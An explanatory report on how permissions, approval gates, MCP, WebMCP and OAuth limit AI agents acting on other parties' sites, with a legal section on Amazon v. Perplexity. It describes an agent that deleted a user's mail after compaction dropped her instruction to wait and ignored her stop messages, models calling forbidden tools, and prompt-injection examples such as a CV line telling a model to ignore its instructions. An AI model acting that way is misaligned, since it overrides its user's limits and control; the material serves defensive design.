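# Permission and approval for AI agents acting in other parties' software

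## Background: the parties, the agent and the gate

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out actions as well as write text. People often want an agent to act in software that somebody else runs, such as a shop's website, a mail service or a multiplayer game. That software is the agent's environment, and people use permissions and approvals to limit what the agent does there. A permission is a standing rule set before the agent acts, for example that it may search for hotels but may not cancel a booking. An approval is a decision to let one proposed action or plan go ahead. Both take effect at a gate, the point in the software where a proposed action is allowed, held for review or refused.

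### One booking, four parties

Suppose a user asks a hosted assistant to book a hotel room for at most $400 on a travel site, using her own account and card. Four parties have a stake in the booking. The user owns the account and pays the bill. The agent host is the company that runs the assistant, meaning the model and the software around it. The operator is the company that runs the travel site and sets terms for who may use it and how. The fourth party is everyone else the booking affects, such as the hotel that sets the room aside or the traveller who would otherwise have taken it. They are not shown an approval prompt and may never learn that an agent made the booking.

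To start the booking, the host's software puts the user's request into the model's context (the text the model takes in before it produces more), along with the host's own instructions and a list of available tools. The model then writes a tool call, which is a named action with stated arguments, such as `search_rooms(dates, max_price=400)`. Nothing happens on the travel site until the host's software reads the call and sends the search to the site. The software then pastes the results back into the context, and the model writes the next call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a model calling tools in a loop on a person's behalf. Some agents click and type on web pages instead, but the loop is the same.

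After a few rounds the model writes `book_room(hotel="Harbour Inn", total=385, card="saved")`. This too is only text, and a gate in the host's software can compare 385 with the user's ceiling before anything else happens. Such a gate can be a proxy, a program between the agent and the service offering the tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built one that reads each call and then forwards it, holds it for the user or blocks it. If the booking passes, it reaches the travel site with a credential that ties it to the user's account. The operator's servers then apply their own gate, checking that the credential is valid and covers bookings, before they charge the card and notify the hotel.

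The two gates have different information. The host's software has the user's request, so it can check the booking against her $400 ceiling. The travel site receives a well-formed order from a logged-in customer. Unless someone has passed the ceiling along, the site can't distinguish a $385 booking she wanted from a $900 one she didn't. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents in shared data systems, calls the line between a model's choice of an action and the action itself the "execution boundary" and describes it as "the only place enforcement is possible".

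### Permissions, approvals and how much to grant

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, uses both permissions and approvals. Anthropic documents three kinds of standing rule. Allow rules let a tool run without a prompt, ask rules bring up a prompt, and deny rules block the call. The software checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. A typical prompt shows the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, and the user can approve it by answering "Yes". The user can also answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which for a command like this one both approves it and saves a permission rule that applies in later sessions on the same project. Claude Code offers that answer only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow.

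Rules can also come from different parties. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish product-level permissions, which are the same for every user of an agent, from user-level ones. Their example is a product-level rule that stops passport details from going to any site except a recognised airline's. This rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a small specialist service, and too loose for one who never wants to share a passport number.

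Computer security's standard principle for granting access is least privilege, which means giving only the access that the task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues apply it to a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. For the hotel booking, least privilege would cover searching, reading listings and making one booking of up to $400 on one card. The user's account probably lets her do much more, such as cancel other trips or change the contact address, and an agent that logs in as her can do all of this unless someone restricts it.

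The surplus matters because agents make mistakes and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone tries to make an agent follow their instructions by planting text in material it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. On the travel site, someone could use a guest review to instruct the agent to book the most expensive suite.

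How often this works depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any agent. When the attacker could revise the text in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to about 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in the application, such as by making a false booking, succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, at about 8% and 29%.

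### Why an instruction to the model is not a permission

Without a gate to enforce it, a good model will usually follow an instruction such as "Ask me before you book", but not always. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, publicly described a case in which an agent didn't follow such an instruction.

Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own Mac mini, to her e-mail. According to her posts, reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger and set off compaction, in which an agent's software replaces a long conversation with a summary because the context is nearly full. By Yue's account,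 the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent then announced that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes her replies from the screenshots: "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". None of them worked, and she had to run to the Mac mini and kill the processes there.

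Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete e-mails. The agent later wrote that hundreds of e-mails had been trashed or archived, but its message is weak evidence. The cause isn't fully settled either. Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but acknowledged that she might have missed something.

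But compaction can produce this behaviour without any such leftover. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a message that told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, it deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the user's condition. When the researchers restated the condition immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions.

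Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same rise in violations, from 0% to 30%, across seven models, but none when the summary kept the rule. How reliably agents follow a rule that is still in their context therefore seems to depend on the model and the set-up. Both papers attribute the loss of rules to the purpose of the summaries, which are written to keep the task moving and so tend to keep the goal and drop the conditions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found in records of real users working with agents that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

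Engineers can largely fix the loss of instructions during compaction. Wang and colleagues stored users' conditions separately and reattached them after each summary, which raised the share that survived from 17% on average to more than 90%. But a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested models that were explicitly forbidden to use particular tools, sometimes including the tool best suited to the task. In adversarial tests, the models called forbidden tools in 4% to 37% of cases. The models at the two ends of that range, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are small and old, and I wouldn't expect rates this high from a leading model.

 

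*Subjects, Not Authors* cites what appears to be the same experiment and gives two more figures. When only the prompt restricted the model, with no list of permitted tools, the rate of unauthorised calls was 48.5% to 68.5%. When a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model received it, the rate was zero, because a call to a tool that the proxy doesn't offer cannot run, whatever the model writes.

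An instruction changes what the model is likely to attempt, while a permission changes what the surrounding software will carry out. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where text in a prompt or an instruction file does not change what the software allows. OpenClaw's documentation calls guardrails in the system prompt "soft guidance only" and assigns hard enforcement to tool policy, approvals and isolation. By default, however, the agent can run commands on its host machine without an approval prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request but acknowledges that such requests help to guide a model's plans.

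If Yue's agent had held a credential that could read mail but not delete it, the lost instruction would have led only to a few failed calls. Yue was both the user and the agent host, so she was the one who could have arranged that. The mail service, as operator, received deletion requests from an account that was authorized to make them.

Written rules of the two kinds look alike, so they are easy to confuse. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) collected 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and compared their security rules with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules that the search picked up had a matching control, depending on how close a match Yan required. A deny rule can block the exact command in "Do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control reads the contents of a commit to enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens". In the hotel request,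 "at most $400" is easy to turn into a permission as long as the tool call states the total price, but the model would still have to judge what counts as "somewhere quiet".

### What agents inherit, and what is new

Much of this machinery is older than agents. An access control list records who may do what to a file or other resource, and a phone prompts its owner to choose from a few fixed answers when an app requests the camera. Michael and Roesner place agent permissions in this line, along with least privilege and failing closed, which means refusing when a check cannot reach an answer. People still grant too much when they face too many prompts. But a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, and an outsider can inspect the code to check whether it needs them. An agent's range of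 actions is open-ended, and the right limits depend on a task that nobody knows until the user types it. Those limits change when "comment on issue 745" becomes "summarize issue 745". The other new difficulty is that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. It takes in the user's request and a stranger's hotel review as one run of text. Database engineers solved the similar problem of SQL injection by passing data separately, so that the database never runs it as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

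### The order of the work

For the hotel booking, the builder of those safeguards starts with the connection, which determines whether a gate can inspect a call that includes a price or only a click somewhere on a page. The builder then needs permission from both the travel site and the user. After that, the builder can write down the limits, including the $400 and the single card, and arrange for a person or a model to review whatever the limits leave open. The builder also has to ensure that the booking that reaches the site is the one that was approved, with the same hotel and the same total. The last step is to test the safeguards with planted reviews and overpriced rooms as well as honest requests, and the builder will usually need to revisit the limits after seeing the results. For that stage, OpenClaw recommends starting with the smallest access that still works and widening it as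 confidence grows.

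## How an agent sees and acts in another party's software

An agent can book the hotel room through the pages that people use, through tools that a server offers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), or through tools that the travel site's own pages declare under WebMCP, a proposed browser feature. A click may reach the approval gate as only a pair of coordinates, while a tool call can carry the hotel, the dates and the total as separate fields.

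### Screenshots, page structure and clicks

An agent can use the ordinary interface without the operator's cooperation. The loop is the same as for tool calls, except that the model receives a screenshot and writes an action, such as a click or some text to type. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, tested agents that had 11 such actions and gave the position of each click on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of the screen. A screenshot takes up about 2,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes text and images), so by default the software running the agents kept only the last four, plus a one-line summary of every earlier step. The model would still have a cancellation policy from six screens ago only if it had mentioned the policy in a summary.

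Other agents read the page's structure. A browser holds each page as a tree of elements and derives from it an accessibility tree, which lists the headings, fields and buttons with the labels that a screen reader announces. The host's software can give the model this tree as text, and the model can then name the button to click. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, gave their page-driven agent only the accessibility tree, because screenshots had lowered its scores in earlier tests.

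When the agent works through the screen, the last step of the hotel booking is a call like `click(x=742, y=618)`. A gate that receives only this call has no price, dates or payee to check. The same call would cancel a booking if a "Cancel" button were at that position. If an advert loads after the screenshot and pushes the page down, the click lands on something else.

A gate inside the browser can look up which element lies at the position of a click and find a button labelled "Confirm booking", with "$385" somewhere above it. It then has to determine whether $385 is the total, the nightly rate or the price before tax, on a page whose layout the operator can change at any time. The agent probably entered the dates several pages earlier, so the gate may not find them on this page. The gate could also inspect the form data that leaves the browser, but the operator chooses the field names and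 doesn't have to document them. The site's address is much easier to check, so a rule such as "no clicks outside the travel site" works well here.

The host can place a gate in the software that turns the model's output into clicks, and a browser maker or an extension's developer can place one in the browser. The operator can check the request when it reaches the site's servers. By then the price and dates are in a form a program can read, but the servers don't have the user's $400 limit.

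### Typed calls through the Model Context Protocol

MCP is an open protocol for connecting models to outside software. The host runs an MCP client, which exchanges messages with an MCP server. The travel site might run that server itself, or another company might build one on top of the site's services.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies how a client finds and calls a server's tools. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, an input schema that defines its arguments and their types, and usually a plain-language description. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns text, images or structured data. If a call includes an arrival date in the past, for example, the server can return an error message that lets the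 model correct the call.

The agent perceives only what the server returns. Small print on the travel site's pages won't reach it unless a tool includes it. In exchange, the gate receives something like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "book_room",
            "arguments": {"hotel": "Harbour Inn",
                          "check_in": "2027-03-12",
                          "check_out": "2027-03-14",
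                          "total_usd": 385,
                          "card": "saved"}}}
```

The gate can check the dates as well as the total against the user's request. The call doesn't include the payee, so the gate has to infer it from the server's address. The word "saved" doesn't identify the card either.

Some typed calls are no easier to check than a click. MCP has no sessions, so a server that must keep information between calls returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back later. The specification's example is a shopping basket. If the travel site worked this way, the final call might be `checkout(basket_id="bsk_7f3e")`, with no price or dates in it. The gate would need a record of what the server had returned about that basket, or would have to request the total before letting the call through.

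A gate that checks each call separately can also miss a limit that applies to several calls together. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each call is within the budget and succeeds, but the total is €1,600. The agent then cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. To prevent such overspending, a gate has to keep a running total that includes calls still in progress.

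The main change in the current version of MCP, the 28 July 2026 revision, is how clients connect. Clients used to open with a handshake, and a session identifier could tie later requests together. Each request now stands alone and carries its own protocol version and client details (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client can first call `server/discover` to learn a server's capabilities, but doesn't have to.

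Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests sent over HTTP must now repeat the method and the tool's name in their headers. A company can therefore run a gateway between its agents and outside servers that blocks `cancel_booking` without reading the message body. A server can also have the client copy chosen arguments into headers. These can include a price if the schema declares it as a whole number of dollars or cents, but not if it uses the more general `number` type. A gateway that reads only headers still depends on the server to reject requests whose headers and body don't match. MCP's *Key Changes* lists a `HeaderMismatch` error for this.

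The same revision removed the ability to resume a broken response. If the connection drops after the site has booked the room but before the client gets the answer, the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new identifier. Unless the server or the gate detects the repeat, the gate could approve the $385 booking twice and the user would have two rooms, a result Trofimov and Novikov call a duplicated effect.

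The host can put a gate in the client, and the operator can put one in the server if the operator runs the server. Anyone the host allows between the client and server can add a proxy or gateway. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but only recommends that clients show the user a call's inputs and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations.

### Tools that a web page declares

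WebMCP defines tools in a form similar to MCP's but doesn't use MCP's messages. In Google Chrome Labs' demonstration site, *WebMCP*, a page offers consultations through a tool named `bookSlot`. The page's script registers the tool with the browser by supplying a name, a description, an input schema and the function to run. The schema requires a date, a time, a name and an e-mail address. An agent in the browser gets the list of tools and calls `bookSlot` with those arguments, and the browser runs the page's function with the user's existing login. A site can also turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool by annotating it.

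An agent must visit a page to find out whether it has tools, according to Google's documentation for web developers (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The agent may also be able to read the page and compare a tool's output with what the user sees. Because the agent reaches the page through the browser, the browser's maker can add a check there, in addition to any in the agent's own software. The site can also add checks on its servers and in the tool's function, where it can ask the user to confirm an action.

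The page can attach two hints to a tool. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends `readOnlyHint` for tools that change nothing, which helps an agent decide when to ask the user, and `untrustedContentHint` for tools that return text from outsiders. On the travel site, a room search would carry `readOnlyHint`, and a tool that returns guest reviews would carry both.

Browsers also restrict which pages can offer tools based on their origin (the protocol, domain and port in a page's address). Suppose the travel site shows a payment company's card form in a frame. Under the default permissions policy, a frame from another origin can't register tools, so the payment company can't offer a `pay` tool unless the travel site adds `allow="tools"` to the frame. A separate setting, `exposedTo`, lists other origins that may use a page's tools.

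If a gate allows a tool because of its origin, that origin must stay the same for as long as the tool exists. In August, Chrome for Developers (2026) stated that WebMCP worked only in origin-isolated documents, which guarantee this. The October version of the page no longer mentions the requirement, so a builder who relies on it should test for it.

WebMCP is still an experiment. The *WebMCP* draft comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group at the W3C, the web's main standards body, but it is not a W3C standard. Chrome is running an origin trial, in which sites sign up to use an unfinished feature with real visitors. Chrome's *Intent to Experiment* sets the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimates a full release in 157. Edge has had its own trial, with an end date of 17 November 2026 according to Microsoft's *WebMCP* page. In early November, an unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, listed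 ChatGPT's desktop app as supporting the feature and Firefox and Safari as undecided. Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products.

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features, had not reached a verdict by 26 October. Its review thread, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), includes the concern that sites will describe their functions to agents in a way that users and screen readers can't access. Users might not know which functions a page offers unless they ask the agent. The developers of WebKit, Safari's browser engine, would rather improve ordinary HTML, which would help people as well as agents. Dominic Farolino of Google, one of WebMCP's main contacts, replied that developers need functions that don't fit into forms. He also argued that agents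 can already put personal data into the wrong site through ordinary pages, and that a web API can't prevent this.

For the hotel booking, the three routes compare as follows.

| | Click at a screen position | MCP call | WebMCP call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | In the image or page text, for the gate to interpret | A field, if the tool takes one | A field, if the tool takes one |
| Dates | Often on an earlier page | Fields, unless the call has only a handle | Fields, unless the page already holds them |
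| Payee | Inferred from the site's address | Inferred from the server's address | Inferred from the page's origin |
| Who can place a gate | Host, browser maker, operator | Host, proxy or gateway, server | Host, browser maker, page, operator |

### Agents that have both routes

Agents usually complete shopping tasks faster and with fewer tokens when they use tools instead of web pages, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. Steiner and colleagues built four simulated shops and gave 91 tasks to agents running on four models from 2025. Agents that used the shops' web pages completed 57% of tasks, averaging 291 seconds and about 241,000 tokens per task. Agents with MCP tools completed 62%, averaging 62 seconds and about 140,000 tokens.

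The comparison isn't quite fair to the page-driven agents, because the MCP servers searched products by meaning while the page-driven agents had only the shops' own text search. The tool-driven agents still did better on baskets and checkouts, which depend less on search, scoring 0.92 against 0.77 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong results. They did slightly worse on vague product searches. In a company's benchmark cited in the TAG thread, page-driven agents cost 5 to 10 times as much per task as agents using WebMCP.

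Other experiments have been less favourable to tools. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three agent frameworks on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and found that adding tools generally raised token use. An agent with a very large tool library spent extra steps looking through it. Fan and colleagues gave the same tools to two versions of a small model on 309 desktop tasks. The success rate rose by 4 percentage points for the version that reasons before acting and fell by 5.9 points for the other.

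Fan and colleagues also found that their agents mostly kept clicking. Even the reasoning model called a tool in only 55 of the 309 tasks, although tools could have helped in 230, and tool calls made up 2.8% of its steps. Larger models call tools more often, but Fan and colleagues cite an earlier result in which strong models did so in only 36.3% of tasks. If the travel assistant can both call tools and click, a booking may bypass a gate that checks only `book_room`, because the agent can press "Confirm booking" on the page. The builder has to put a gate on clicks too, or stop the agent from clicking on payment pages.

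### Why a gate can't rely on the tool's own description

A typed call is easy to read, but the tool's author decides what its fields mean. Neither MCP nor WebMCP verifies that a tool's description matches its code. In an objection quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, WebKit cites the WebMCP specification's statement that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior".

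Mismatches between a tool's description and its code are common even without an attacker. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. A language model looked first for agreement and then for disagreement, with a further step to settle conflicts, and found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools. The figure depends on the model's judgement, and a small share of the servers accounted for most of the problems. The most common fault was a description that covered more than the code could do, which mainly wastes the agent's time. Undeclared effects matter more for a gate. In the paper's illustration, a tool described as only looking up the weather also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

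A tool can also work as designed and still produce the wrong result. In an example from InfoQ (2026), a refund tool uses an out-of-date refund policy, so the agent makes a valid call and the site issues the wrong refund without reporting an error.

Chrome for Developers (2026) warns agent builders that a hostile site can hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description. The model reads these before it calls any tool, so a gate that examines only calls cannot keep the instructions out of the context. An honest site can also pass on an attack, for example when a tool's output includes a guest review that contains instructions. If the site has set `untrustedContentHint`, the host can mark off the output and tell the model to treat it as data, but a hostile site can omit the hint.

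Under the same advice, builders should assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. This exception is too generous for an unknown site, which could avoid a prompt by marking a tool that takes a deposit as read-only. MCP is stricter and requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The browser-control tool agent-browser applies a similar rule to WebMCP and does not let a page's hints bypass the host's controls.

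Hints are still useful for adding checks. If a server marks `cancel_booking` with MCP's `destructiveHint`, the host can ask the user first with little downside. If the hint is missing, the host shouldn't treat the tool as harmless. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined the code of MCP servers and hosts and classed OpenAI's Codex CLI among the hosts that base confirmation on annotations. With LangChain's MCP adapters, which connect agents to MCP tools, developers have to opt into confirmation. If a server author only sets the hint, the user may therefore never be asked to confirm.

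Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry and found that many carried annotations, but these gave only coarse hints about each call. Even accurate annotations can't fully express, for example, whether the site can hold a room before payment or how a client can safely undo a booking.

The host can instead keep its own list of the servers and tools it has examined, noting what it judges each one to do, and treat everything else as able to spend money or delete data. It can then check the arguments against the user's request. But the operator still controls the charge. A faulty or dishonest `book_room` could accept `total_usd=385` and charge $900, and the host would learn of it only from the result or the card statement. A $400 limit set with the card's issuer would stop that charge.

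## Getting the operator's permission as well as the user's

A limit on the card protects the user's money but not the operator, who may not want agents on the travel site or may want them only on certain terms. An operator who wants them usually gives permission through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to her account with another company without sharing her password.

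### An OAuth grant, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization optional, and the rules in its *Authorization* document are based on a subset of OAuth 2.1. Under these rules, the hotel booking would go roughly as follows, with invented scope names because each operator chooses its own.

1. The host's software sends a request to the travel site's MCP server without a credential. The server refuses with HTTP status 401. Its reply names the scope that the request needs, say `hotels:search`, and points to a file that identifies the site's authorization server, which issues credentials.
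2. The software gives the authorization server a client ID. In the method MCP now recommends, this is a web address where the host publishes a short description of its software, including the addresses to which a login may return. The authorization server fetches the description and checks it.
3. The software opens the authorization server's consent page in the user's browser. She logs in there, reads which assistant wants which scopes, and agrees.
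4. The browser carries a one-time code back to the software, which exchanges it for an access token. The software also has to present a secret that it generated beforehand, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The software attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that it covers the scope, and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server.
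6. When the token expires, the software can get another without going back to the user, provided the authorization server also gave it a refresh token. MCP clients can't assume that it will.
7. To end the arrangement, the user or the operator revokes the grant, usually in the account's settings. The server must answer an invalid token with another 401. But a server that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will go on accepting it until it expires.

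The user gives her permission on the consent page, but the operator has already given its own by deciding which scopes exist and which clients to accept. The travel site could let agents search but offer no scope for booking, or accept one company's assistant and refuse another's.

The assistant doesn't need booking access while the user is still comparing hotels. If it calls `book_room` with a token that covers only searches, the server should return status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the scopes it requires. The software can then take the user back to the consent page for a token that also covers booking, which MCP calls step-up authorization. It should request the old scopes along with the new one, or the new token might allow booking but not searching. Servers should name all the missing scopes at once, because otherwise the user may have to consent several times for one booking.

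This arrangement depends on the operator setting it up carefully. If the first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client falls back to requesting every scope in the server's published list. Under MCP, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but if an operator publishes all its scopes there, these agents will request all of them from the start.

An agent may also connect to many servers that its developer has never examined, and one of them may be hostile. Suppose the assistant also uses a restaurant guide run by a thief. MCP requires the software to name the intended server whenever it requests a token, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. The thief therefore can't use a token sent to the guide to access the user's account on the travel site.

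*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains how the July 2026 revision added protection for the login itself. The software uses its client credentials only with the authorization server that issued them. It also records which authorization server it is about to use and, if the reply names a different issuer, discards it, so that it doesn't send the travel site's one-time code to the thief. If an authorization server hasn't declared that its replies will name it, it can still leave the name out, and the software then proceeds without this check. Tabata notes that none of these ideas is new to OAuth, but that they matter more for agents because agents' tasks can run long after the user has left and may need more access along the way.

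### What a scope leaves out

A token with the scope `bookings:write` lets the assistant make bookings. It doesn't limit the assistant to one booking, to the nights of 12 and 13 March or to $400. The assistant could book ten suites with it, and the travel site would accept every request as authorized.

MCP lets a server work out which scopes a call needs from its arguments, so the travel site could require an extra scope for any booking above $1,000. But the operator would set that threshold, presumably for all its customers, so somebody has to record this user's $400 limit for this trip in another form.

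### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that clicks through the travel site in the user's logged-in browser doesn't need a token. The operator's servers receive what look like ordinary customer requests. American courts have been considering what an operator can do about this since November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of an AI browser called Comet.

Perplexity's Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon in the user's account. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity about a year earlier to stop using agents in its store, and Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that Amazon refused authorization before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to add labels that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant's requests. After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter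 failed, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it, and it also allows civil suits.

Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a case about a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent, decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* summarises the rule from the case. A site's operator may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their credentials with that party, and anyone who continues after a cease-and-desist letter is acting without authorization.

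On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied that rule to Comet and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while a case is pending. It barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's protected systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The order never took full effect, because Chesney allowed a seven-day pause, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it for the length of the appeal.

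Much of the appeal depended on analogies. Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes into Amazon's computers itself, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in support of Perplexity that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers.

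On 4 August the Ninth Circuit agreed and vacated the injunction. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes how the court understood the traffic to flow. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for the next operation on the page. The browser then sends the result to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

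This mattered because the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system. Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's computers, and the Assistant couldn't have violated the statute, which applies to persons, because the court regarded it as a tool. That left the user, whom Amazon allows into her own account. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The older rule therefore still applies to companies whose own systems contact the site.

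The court also invoked the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute against liability. Under Amazon's theory, people might have been committing a crime just by using Comet. The court found little evidence of the harm needed to justify an injunction. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the court thought this argument was weak. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince the judges either.

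The distinction is clear, but it depends more on the route of the traffic than on who decides what to click. Perplexity's servers would give the same instructions if the browser ran in Perplexity's own data centre. The court seems to have been aware of this, since it declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent, or with servers that contact the site directly, would be accessing the site itself. In the hotel example, the assistant's host sends requests to the travel site from its own servers, so if the operator objected, the host's position would be closer to that of Power Ventures than to that of Perplexity.

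ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss the statute requires. The court also left contract and tort claims open, and in a footnote it preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Such claims can be expensive. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, won on the CFAA in the same appeals court but still faced a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction after a lower court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

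Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. If that dispute is about how the traffic reached Amazon, it concerns the fact on which the August ruling rests.

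Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Shoppers saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. The notice was aimed at customers because they had accepted those terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises the same problem in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He says that if Perplexity isn't liable, Amazon might pursue its users. A lawsuit against a shopper seems unlikely to me, but a suspended account is a more realistic risk. X's head of product has already threatened to ban users who experiment with automated access.

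### Should users have a right to delegate?

The courts have been applying a 1986 law to this question, but some scholars would rather settle it afresh. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that someone who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. They reason from the ordinary idea of delegated authority, in which a delegate only exercises an entitlement that the principal already has. On this view, if the user may book a room on the travel site, her assistant may book it for her.

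Pattison and colleagues add duties for both sides. The agent should disclose its purpose and who authorized it, and the operator should disclose how it treats agents, since many operators now secretly block agents or degrade their access. An operator should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and in the least restrictive way available. They also object to treating agents like the scrapers that the existing rules were written for. Scrapers mostly did things that no individual user could do, often to profit the company running them, whereas a host can limit an agent to what its user could have done by hand.

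The best reply is that this argument assumes what is in dispute. The user's entitlement comes from an agreement with the operator, and that agreement may cover only her own use, just as a gym member can't send a friend in her place. But the gym loses a membership fee when the friend comes in, whereas the travel site sells the same room to the same customer whether she or her agent makes the booking. I think the argument shifts the burden of proof to the operator, who has to say what harm the agent does and may have a good answer.

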